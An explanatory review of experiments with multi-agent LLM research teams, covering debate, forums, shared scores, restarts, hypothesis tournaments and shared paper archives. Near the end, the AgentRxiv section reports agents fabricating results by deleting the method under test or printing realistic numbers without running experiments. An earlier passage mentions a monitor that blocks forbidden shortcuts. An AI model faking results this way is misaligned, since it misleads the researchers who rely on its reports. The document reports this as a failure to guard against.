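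A small follow-up with 50 problems used DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model. It solved every problem when given all the facts, but none when the facts were divided among debating agents. About 94% of its text was private thinking, which presumably left little for the other agents to read. Stronger models may share more, so results from these two models are weak evidence about current research agents. The result still supports having agents put all their evidence into a shared file before they discuss it. One agent with all the facts used 777 tokens per problem, while the debate used 23,604.

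A group can also waste a member's knowledge even after that member has shared it. Pappu and colleagues (2026) describe teams of agents that lose the benefit of their best member's knowledge by compromising between that member's view and the others' views. Averaging is sensible when errors are independent and similar in size, but it makes the answer worse when one agent has good reason to be right. In a research group, the view of the agent that ran the decisive experiment should therefore count for more than the views of agents that only read about it.

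### Dialogues that produce research ideas

Agreement between agents is less useful for generating research ideas than for answering exam questions, because there is no known right answer and a group usually wants several different ideas. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested how the design of a dialogue affects the ideas it produces. GPT-4o mini proposed, criticised and revised ideas on seven topics in AI. The researchers varied the number of critics, the number of rounds and the characters the model played, and generated 7,000 ideas in total.

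Variety is the share of ideas left after removing near-duplicates. To judge quality, GPT-4 compared each design's ideas with those from a baseline in which the model criticised its own work once. The last column gives the share of the ten best-rated ideas that came from the design rather than the baseline, so 50% means the two were equal.

| Design | Ideas that were not near-duplicates | Share of the top ten |
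|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | – |
| One round of self-criticism (the baseline) | 77% | – |
| Three critics at the same time | 80% | 41% |
| Three rounds with one critic | 85% | 52% |
| A critic from another field | 76% | 55% |
| A proposer from another field | 81% | 45% |

More rounds of criticism clearly increased variety but hardly changed quality. The critic from another field did best on quality, but its small lead shrank to 52% among the top forty ideas. Ueda and colleagues also conclude that more varied critics make ideas more feasible, but their tournament measured only overall preference, and no human judged the ideas.

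Most of these designs used one model in several roles rather than agents with separate information. The larger designs also made more calls to the model, so some of the variety may come from the extra computation. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025) likewise reports more varied ideas when agents have different characters. A group that needs many starting points can easily try giving its proposers different characters and adding a few rounds of criticism. Neither study shows that the extra ideas lead to better research.

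### A forum compared with debate

Cui and colleagues compared their forum, AgentPanel, with Du and colleagues' debate procedure on two benchmarks for scientific ideas, using 100 topics from each. On LiveIdeaBench, judge models rate each idea for originality, feasibility and clarity on a scale up to 10. The "fluency" score measures how much ideas on the same topic differ. "Flexibility" reflects how well a system does on its weaker topics, and the benchmark calculates it from the other four scores.

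| LiveIdeaBench | Originality | Feasibility | Clarity | Fluency | Flexibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, all models | 5.57 | 5.08 | 5.42 | 8.71 | 5.92 | 6.14 |
| Forum, answers by GLM-5 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 6.20 | 8.83 | 6.73 | 6.86 |
| Debate, GLM-5 | 6.77 | 4.08 | 5.85 | 7.48 | 5.75 | 5.99 |

The mixed forum leads the debate overall, 6.14 to 5.99, because its ideas differ more from one another, which is an advantage for a group that wants a broad choice. But on the three scores for single ideas, the forum averages 5.36 and the debate 5.57. The forum also included weaker models, while the debate used only GLM-5, the forum's best performer.

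When only GLM-5's answers are compared, the forum outscored the debate by 6.86 to 5.99, and by 6.20 to 5.57 on the scores for single ideas. The debate still produced more original ideas, but they were much less feasible. This comparison is fairer to the forum but not fully matched, because the other participants on the forum included different models, while those in the debate were all copies of GLM-5. The 300 forum answers came from at least seven models, so the GLM-5 figures are probably based on a few dozen answers.

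IdeaBench starts from published papers. It measures how similar a generated idea is to the paper's idea, and how often judges rank the generated ideas above the paper's for novelty and feasibility. All scores run from 0 to 1, and each pair in the table lists the forum's score first and the debate's second.

| IdeaBench | Similarity | Novelty | Feasibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
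| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.59 / 0.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.48 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.52 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.50 |

The forum had the higher average with all four models, mainly because its ideas were more feasible and closer to the published ones. Novelty was about equal. Judges usually considered the published idea more feasible than the generated ones, even those from the forum.

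The two protocols differ in more than their communication channel. On LiveIdeaBench, Cui and colleagues ran the debate with three agents for ten rounds, then judged the last three of its 30 answers and answers 28 to 30 from each forum thread. On IdeaBench, they compared the third round of a debate with forum answers 7 to 9. This matches the number of main answers written so far, but by the tenth round of a debate, each agent has revised its idea nine times after reading both peers' answers. A forum answer may be a new idea from an agent that has read only the question, or from one that has read most of the thread. Cui and colleagues also didn't count the replies that forum agents write, or match the number of tokens.

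The most important missing comparison is with the forum agents working alone. These agents had different characters and styles of response, and some used different models, which could produce varied ideas without any communication. Debate may have done worse because repeated revision pulled its agents towards one idea. If so, the results are evidence against ten rounds of debate, not for forums. A fair test would give the same agents the same number of tokens and let them read all the posts, a few or none.

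AgentPanel has also operated as a public website since March 2026. By 1 August it had 467 agents and 284 human users, but people had written only 93 of the 208,786 answers and comments. Nearly 80% of the total were comments at the third level of a thread, where agents replied to replies. Most answers and comments received no votes. Those with at least three upvotes or stars scored higher on originality, feasibility and clarity, so votes may help readers find good ideas. But agents cast nearly all the votes and other models gave the scores, so the difference in scores partly reflects agreement between models.

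Twenty researchers tried the forum with their own questions. Of these, 65% preferred it to their usual AI tools for finding a broad range of directions, and 45% preferred it for finding feasible ideas. They rated the replies to their follow-up questions highest, at 6.6 out of 7. The participants knew which system they were rating and compared it with their experience of other tools. The study didn't check whether any of the ideas worked.

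## Experiments on research problems with a running score

On some research problems, agents can score every attempt as they work, so an agent can check that a peer's program is faster or smaller before building on it. In a debate without a scorer, agents can rely only on one another's arguments. Several studies from 2026 compared groups of agents on problems with a score. In most of these studies, the groups differed in more than whether they communicated, so communication may not account for all of the gains.

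### Puzzle games

Park and colleagues started with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent sees a grid of numbers, tries the available controls and must work out the rules and goal from what happens. Each game has six to ten levels, and the agent can tell it is on the right track when it clears one. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails most of them.

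Under the rules described earlier, each team kept a shared log and a record of scores, and each agent had a numbered slot and its own approach. Each agent played its own copy of the game, so a peer's list of winning moves helped only if the agent made those moves itself. Agents in a team had to wait for slower teammates at regular intervals, and could read and write notes during the wait without using up any of their limited actions. Agents working separately did not have these pauses, so some of the teams' advantage may come from the pauses rather than the messages.

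For each game, the researchers ran 64 separate agents, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five. They then had to work out how often the best of k separate agents would solve a game. Suppose s of n separate runs succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the runs, and C(n − s, k) of these picks contain only failures. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

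In the game FT09, 6 of the 64 agents succeeded. There are 41,664 ways to pick three of the 64, and 30,856 of them contain only failures, so the chance of picking at least one success (best@3) is 1 − 0.741, or 25.9%. Teams of three solved the game 90% of the time.

Over all 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2%. The whole difference for teams of five comes from four games:

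| Game | Successes among 64 separate agents | Best of five separate agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% |

It would take 33 separate agents to match the 8.0% average. By the formula, they would solve FT09 99% of the time and AR25 and SB26 about half the time, but would never solve LP85, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the teams' success on that game. Teams of five also got further on average in 18 of the 25 games and fell behind by no more than one level in the other seven.

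Communication puts teams behind at first, because agents use tokens to claim slots and read notes before there is much useful to read. Separate agents had solved more games than teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. By the end, the teams had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. Even so, separate agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five to match its success rate.

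Teams also need enough actions to explore. On LP85 and SB26, Park and colleagues divided one agent's allowance of actions among a team of five. The team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance, and on LP85 it never got past the first level. They also gave one agent a whole team's allowance, but that agent never finished SB26, so a longer run was no substitute for a team.

### Programs that agents improve together

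In the next task, which is closer to research, agents write a program that packs pieces made of one to ten squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden test cases, and agents can submit as often as they like. In three-hour runs, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 and the best of 60 separate agents scored 0.883. Both groups used the same number of agent-hours, but each team had only two processor cores, the same as each separate agent. The best earlier result was 0.894.

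The winning team's log shows agents building on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the proposal but not the code, and wrote a version fast enough to try every orientation of a piece within the two-second time limit. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle. Other teams considered the same search but ran into the time limit, so the idea was of little use without a fast implementation.

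Park and colleagues report only the best run of each kind, so their results show what a team can achieve but not its typical performance. In longer runs of up to 72 hours, they compared two teams of four with twelve separate agents, once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with Sonnet 4.6. With Opus, the best team scored 0.922 and the best separate agent 0.893. With Sonnet, the scores were 0.910 and 0.891.

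Their last task closely resembles the invented classifier example. Agents had 96 hours to make the smallest program, counting both code and weights, that identifies at least 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the smallest human solution. The team was behind for about the first hour and passed the human result after about 20 hours. There was only one team, so luck may have played a part, but the gap is large and none of the separate agents beat the human result.

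The four agents started with different designs. When one of them found a compact network that reuses the same filters nine times, the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Convergence this fast is harmful in several of the theoretical models, but here the agents went on to improve different parts of the shared network. Much later, one agent's version was 1,993 bytes when the best was 1,970. The agent combined its version with a peer's final layer, which Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents could not have done, and reached 1,959 bytes.

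### When the score comes too late

Park and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a running score matters. Suppose a task needs m improvements in a row, and let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i would take to find improvement j. A separate agent has to find all of them itself, while a team needs only one agent to find each:

T_best = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ
T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose agent A would need one hour to find the first improvement and five to find the second, and agent B would need four hours for the first and two for the second. Working apart, each finishes after six hours. If they share, A finds the first improvement after one hour and B finds the second two hours later, so the team finishes in three hours. The model assumes that sharing takes no time and that any agent can continue from a peer's work immediately.

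If each agent finds improvements at an average rate of λ per hour, k agents need m/(kλ) hours on average to find m improvements. If the agents have converged on only g different searches, they need m/(gλ) hours, so five agents that all try the same things are no faster than one.

When m = 1, the two formulas give the same time and the team has no advantage. A task effectively has m = 1 if agents can't tell whether they have made progress until the end. Park and colleagues tested such a case with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official test runs only after the agents have finished. Single agents solved 52.5% of the tasks and teams of two solved 60.7%. Two agents working separately solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either passed.

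The gap between the last two figures is about one and a half tasks, so it may be due to chance. The comparison also favours the separate agents, because they leave two solutions and the official test picks the right one. A user without that test would have to guess which to keep. Agents can sometimes write their own tests, but in one of these tasks the available check covered only part of what the official test required, so an agent could pass it with an incomplete solution. Even so, the result shows no sign of the large gains seen on the other tasks.

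### Teams that forget

Teams slow down even when they have a running score. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the agents' own histories. Its teams used a simple protocol in which an agent could read its three teammates' programs and scores before each attempt, but the agents exchanged no messages. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all groups working on a task had the same amount of money to spend.

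As a run went on, agents made smaller changes and thought less about each one. On a programming-contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, the typical change in a team shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the reasoning behind it from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, single agents produced nothing in 532 of 763 turns, almost always because they declared that no further progress was possible. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 processor cycles, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team with forgetting reached 1,077.

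Forgetting means stopping all the agents, deleting their contexts and every program except the best, and starting new agents from that program. Tan and colleagues tested this on groups that had stalled on the rectangle problem, giving each group another 30 attempts per agent, either with or without its history. They repeated every condition three times.

| Group | Best score at the start | Gain after continuing | Gain after forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost of forgetting |
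|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 984,380 | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting helped all three groups, whether or not they communicated, and it cost less because fresh agents have less text to process. The table gives much weaker evidence about communication. The team gained the most after forgetting, but it started from a lower score than the separate agents and ended near 1,040,000, compared with their 1,053,000. The team's gains also varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so the difference between 9.2% and 7.0% could easily be due to chance.

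The main experiment has a similar problem. A team that restarted three times, forgetting its work each time, beat four separate agents on all four tasks, by 10% on average, but the separate agents never forgot. A fair test of communication would need separate agents that also forget throughout the run. The best available evidence comes from before the team's first restart, when neither group had forgotten anything. The team was then 13% ahead on one task, a grid-navigation puzzle, and slightly behind on the rectangle problem.

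In one run on the simulated processor, forgetting and communication did work together. The team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the restart, a fresh agent tried a completely new way to read the data, but its first version took 1,409 cycles and its second only matched the old record. It then borrowed a trick from a peer's code and reached 1,136. A long history might have kept the agent from trying such a large change, and it might have given up after the first two attempts if it had been working alone.

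In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people explored less when they could reload their best route. The restarted agents also began from a saved solution, but they made much larger changes than agents that continued. The record of past attempts may hinder agents more than the saved solution does.

Deleting that record also deletes the evidence of failed attempts, so fresh agents may repeat them. Repeating them matters little when an attempt costs less than 25 cents, as it did on the rectangle problem, and much more when an experiment takes a day. Each further restart also tends to help less. In the main experiment on the rectangle problem, the first restart raised the score by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%.

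### Starting directions and convergence

Deleting histories gives a group fresh agents but doesn't make them differ from one another. In a study of how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, Wen and colleagues tried to make the agents differ from the start. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents with a shared forum scored 0.97 after five days (800 agent-hours in total), at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four known methods.

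This comparison shows that agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score, but it doesn't show whether the forum helped, because the study includes no run without one. The methods also worked less well outside the original setting. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, where the improvement of half a point was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original setting, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

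The study directly tested the effect of starting directions. In one group of nine agents, each received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity. Another group of nine received none. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The entropy of their ideas fell quickly, and their final score was a little under three times the human score, well below 0.97. The agents with directions kept a wider range of ideas and improved faster.

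In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried more detailed directions by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded convincing but didn't work. An agent with a vague direction could drop a bad idea after a small experiment, but an agent assigned a specific idea kept using computing time on it. The study's advice to give each agent a local copy of all findings also comes only from development runs.

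A follow-up study suggests that convergence is not always harmful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train ten kinds of fault out of other models, one at a time. For each fault, four agents first wrote a shared survey of the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

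1. The agent reads the survey and the ranking of all methods so far, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method, which it can't change once results are in.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scores it, and the result goes to the forum with the code.

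Each round begins in a fresh session with a file that lists what the agent has already tried and how each attempt scored. The agent loses less this way than if everything were deleted, because its failures stay on record. The protocol also prescribes more of the work than the earlier study's did, since every method needs a written paper and approval before training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents would do better without these steps, but the steps make the results easier for people to check.

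The agents mostly proposed similar methods. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used one of a group of methods that train a model to prefer some answers over others. The scores still kept rising, and across the ten faults, the variety of ideas had no clear relation to performance. Giving five agents different directions, each written by a human researcher, didn't help either.

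The two studies may disagree for several reasons. The follow-up dealt with faults that researchers have studied for years, so the most popular technique may have been a good one. All the agents also read the same survey. On two of the faults, they switched from one type of training to another when the second began to score better. The 98% figure also depends on how broadly one defines a technique. Anthropic describes how agents varied this one, for example by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it produce better training examples.

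To force novelty, Chen and colleagues also had a judge model reject proposals that were too close to existing work. On the two faults they tested, the resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A group can therefore push its agents away from the obvious technique without losing much on the score, but the new method may not work better outside those benchmarks.

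Identical agents can also converge before reading anything from one another. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". Restricting what agents read can't prevent this convergence.

### Groups with and without a forum

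Chen and colleagues ran agents on a sycophancy problem with and without a forum and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed. The agents closed 23.3% with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition ran only once, and the complete system's score differed between the two comparisons by about six percentage points, as much as the forum's apparent benefit. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the forum helps.

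In a larger comparison from Anthropic, 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two arrangements used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

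Much of the group's advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look, which separate agents could also be given. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so anyone trying to find as many as possible has reason to use both. The agents with the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, which may save more tokens over longer runs.

### Criticism before experiments

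On a forum like these, agents mostly discuss results. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, had agents discuss experiments before running them, since criticism costs far less than an hour on a graphics processor. Their usual group has three analysts, which propose experiments, and six experimenters, which run them. The group starts without teams or a plan:

1. All the agents post research directions, criticise one another's and vote on whether to keep discussing.
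2. When a majority wants to stop, one analyst writes down the teams, each with its own direction.
3. Analysts add two experiments at a time to their team's queue. At least one should be ambitious, and neither may repeat a recorded failure unless the analyst explains what is different.
4. Experimenters take experiments from the queue and post every result, including failures, where all teams can read it.
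5. When progress stops, the discussion reopens, and the agents can merge, split or close teams.

The system also guards against lucky scores. All the agents build on the same best program, so if they accept a program that scored well by chance, every later comparison is wrong. The system estimates σ, the standard deviation of the score across runs of the same program with different random numbers. It accepts an improvement of more than 2σ immediately, and a smaller one only if a second run also beats the old program.

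Gao and colleagues compared the system with a single agent at training a small language model, scored by how well the model predicts text. The group needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took the single agent 65. Both then continued from the group's best program. The group recorded seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent found none in 100. The group also used more tokens, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of communication from those of having several agents.

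Their tests with parts of the system removed are more informative. "No comments" means agents could see shared results but couldn't discuss proposals or results across teams. "No sharing" means every agent worked alone. Higher scores are better on the first three tasks, and lower scores are better on the last.

| Task | Complete system | No comments | No sharing | Teams fixed in advance | No analysts |
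|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in heart cells | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.738 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 | 0.628 | 0.858 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| Training a language model | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 | 0.9817 |

The complete system did best on every task, but the contribution of each part varied widely. On both drug tasks, agents that shared nothing did better than agents that shared results without commenting on them. On cell communication, the agents that shared nothing did far worse. One explanation for the drug results is that a shared record can mislead a group if nobody criticises what goes into it. But each condition ran only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

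In three runs on the language model, the complete system scored 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so noise can change a score by almost 0.002. The table contains the best of the three. Gao and colleagues also gave a group the same starting teams as the complete system but didn't let it reorganise them. It scored 0.9794, within the range of the three complete runs, so this is little evidence that reorganising helps. A group that chose its own teams and then kept them scored 0.9806, compared with 0.9833 for teams that the researchers had fixed in advance. This is somewhat better evidence for letting agents choose their initial teams, though it again comes from single runs.

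Adding more agents did not reliably improve the results. On the language model, groups of two, four and nine agents all reached about 0.978, while a group of fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. On a task about how strongly variants of a virus protein bind to human cells, the score fell from 0.874 with two agents to 0.670 with nine and 0.506 with fourteen. Larger groups can still save time by running several experiments at once if they have enough graphics processors. With four processors instead of one, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes to 4.4. The agents still needed time to read, discuss and decide what to run next, so the time did not fall to a quarter.

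## Reports from small AI research teams

In the experiments with a running score, agents could often test an attempt within minutes. Laboratory tests of whether a new protein binds to a virus take much longer, so a team has to choose what to test with little feedback. Several research groups have built prototypes in which a few agents with assigned roles make such choices through meetings, debates or written papers.

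### Scripted meetings

The Virtual Lab comes from James Zou's group at Stanford, and Stanford University (2025) announced its publication in Nature in July 2025. One agent plays the principal investigator, the head of a research group. Others play specialists, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and one plays a critic. As Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* explains, a human researcher writes the agenda for each meeting and sets the number of rounds. Lecture slides from Stanford University show how a team meeting runs:

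1. The specialists respond to the agenda one after another.
2. The critic comments on their responses.
3. The lead agent draws the contributions together and asks questions, which begin the next round.
4. After the last round, the lead agent writes a summary with an answer.

In an individual meeting, a single agent carries out one task, with or without the critic. The system can also hold the same meeting five times in parallel and merge the five summaries into one answer. This fits the theory of pooled judgements, since the meetings can't influence one another before each reaches its own answer.

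The researchers asked the team to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents built a procedure from three existing programs. ESM, a language model for proteins, picked out promising sequences. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each nanobody would attach to the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The preprint *The Virtual Lab* reports that this procedure produced 92 designs. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* reports that two of them looked particularly promising against new strains in laboratory tests.

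The laboratory tests are good evidence that the designs work, because the agents had no influence on the tests. They are much weaker evidence that the meetings helped, since a single agent that chose the same three programs might have arrived at similar nanobodies. One of the researchers told The Stanford Daily that the agents "were too agreeable with each other" (*Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*), a problem that a critic is supposed to correct. To measure how well it does so, someone would have to hold the same meetings without the critic and test those designs too.

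The human contribution is also easy to underestimate. An editorial, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, reports that people wrote about 1% of the text. But a short agenda can determine what a long discussion is about, and people also chose among the outputs of the parallel meetings, according to a public review on PREreview.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, hold a more tightly regulated meeting at the start of a project in materials science. Agents running on different models each read the literature and propose a direction. Their "round table" then has three rules:

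- Every claim must cite what it is based on or carry a label that marks it as unverified.
- In the first round, each agent must give a reasoned verdict on every other agent's proposal.
- In later rounds, an agent may speak only if it has new reasoning or evidence.

A chair ends the discussion when the agents agree or reach a limit on rounds. The rules address weaknesses of an open chat by preventing silence from being taken as agreement in the first round and repetition from adding weight to a claim. The rules don't ensure that a cited paper supports the claim, so someone still has to check.

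### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist keeps many hypotheses and ranks them, whereas a meeting usually ends with one answer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its agents work together without holding a conversation. A supervisor gives them tasks from a queue, and a shared memory holds the state of the work. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third compares them in pairs. A fourth writes improved versions of the best ones, which compete with the originals rather than replacing them. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the software adds this summary to all the other agents' prompts.

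For a match between two highly ranked hypotheses, the ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns and then picks a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison. The results feed into an Elo rating, a method from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

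where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start at 1200. Suppose one of them meets a hypothesis rated 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. Its expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while its opponent drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops by only 8 points, because the loss was likely anyway. The ratings make it possible to rank hypotheses that have never met.

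Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. This evidence is partly circular because the same system writes and rates the hypotheses, so it may only be getting better at writing hypotheses that it rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues therefore checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. However, exam answers are easier to judge than open hypotheses.

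Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three single models on 11 research goals the experts had set. Co-Scientist received the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. In a separate comparison by Elo rating, Co-Scientist eventually scored well ahead, although newer single models such as o3-mini-high were competitive with much less computation.

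The most direct evidence about the protocol comes from a test of its debates. On 2,000 pairs of ideas drawn without regard to rating, a simulated debate picked the better idea more reliably than a simple comparison when the system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not when it ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, debate was more reliable with both models, and with the older one it also almost eliminated a bias towards whichever idea came second. This supports saving debates for close contests between good ideas. The evidence for rewriting the best hypotheses is less certain. Rewriting raised the share of right answers on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points.

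Laboratories have since tested some of the hypotheses. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts chose five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. In a harder test, the system could suggest only drugs without earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In one line of leukaemia cells, it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia control cells. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that affected those lines would also harm the control cells.

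In a project on liver scarring, the system proposed three new drug targets, and drugs for two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Another group asked the system how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which the group had already discovered but not yet published. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that these pieces use the tails of many different viruses.

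This last case is the best evidence for the ranking, though it covers only one question. The system ranked the right hypothesis first, and no expert had to pick it from a list. In the other two projects, the successes depended on both the system's ranking and the experts' selection.

### A shared archive of papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an archive through which separate "laboratories" of AI agents communicate by uploading their finished papers and searching for earlier ones. Each laboratory is a small team of agents with roles such as doctoral student and professor, and it follows a fixed workflow of literature review, experiments and writing.

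The task was to find prompting methods that improve the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model, on 500 mathematics problems. Without a special method, the model solved 70.2% of them. Before each new project, a laboratory read five papers from the archive and five by human researchers. In the version without the archive, the laboratory read only papers by human researchers.

| Arrangement | Papers written | Best accuracy | Cost |
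|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory without the archive | 40 | 73.8% | not reported |
| One laboratory with the archive | 40 | 78.2% | $92.0 |
| Three laboratories sharing the archive | 120 | 79.8% | $279.6 |

The first two rows differ greatly, and only access to the archive changed between them. But the single laboratory's archive contained only its own earlier papers, so the comparison measures the value of remembering past work rather than of communicating with others.

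The laboratories in the third row did communicate, but they also wrote three times as many papers and cost three times as much. A fairer comparison uses averages. The best methods of the three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%. The gap of 1.3 percentage points amounts to six or seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Sharing may still have saved time, since the parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single one needed 23. But if that means seven papers per laboratory, the three had written about 21 in total by then, nearly as many as the single laboratory.

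All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the laboratories chose their methods using the same 500 problems on which the final scores were measured. But the single laboratory's best method also worked on other problems. For example, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%.

More seriously, some papers contained invented results. When a program failed, the part of the system that repairs code sometimes deleted the method under test and left a placeholder, or wrote code that printed realistic numbers without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automatic reviewers encouraged this by giving better marks to papers that reported higher scores. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. The other laboratories had no such protection, because they could read a paper as soon as it entered the archive. The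 risk is greater in archives that hundreds of agents use.

### Agents that can stop an investigation

One remedy is to require a second agent's approval before the work continues. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, built a physics laboratory on this principle. Its agents studied the quantum spins of defects in diamond. A manager agent passed documents between proposers, a principal investigator, a computational researcher and an experimentalist. At each decision point, the assessment had to end with an explicit verdict and reasons. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits.

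The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours and accepted none from the first 17 batches. The proposers were copies of the same model and could not see one another's work, yet 52 of their first 56 new proposals belonged to a few families of ideas that the principal investigator kept rejecting. The manager then got more varied ideas by putting these families on a list of forbidden topics. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

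The project that finally passed was a revised version of a rejected one. Its goal was to find how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how the spins respond to any sequence of up to L pulses. The proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements are enough. The principal investigator then proved that the exact minimum is L² + 1, which for three pulses reduces the number from 91 to 10.

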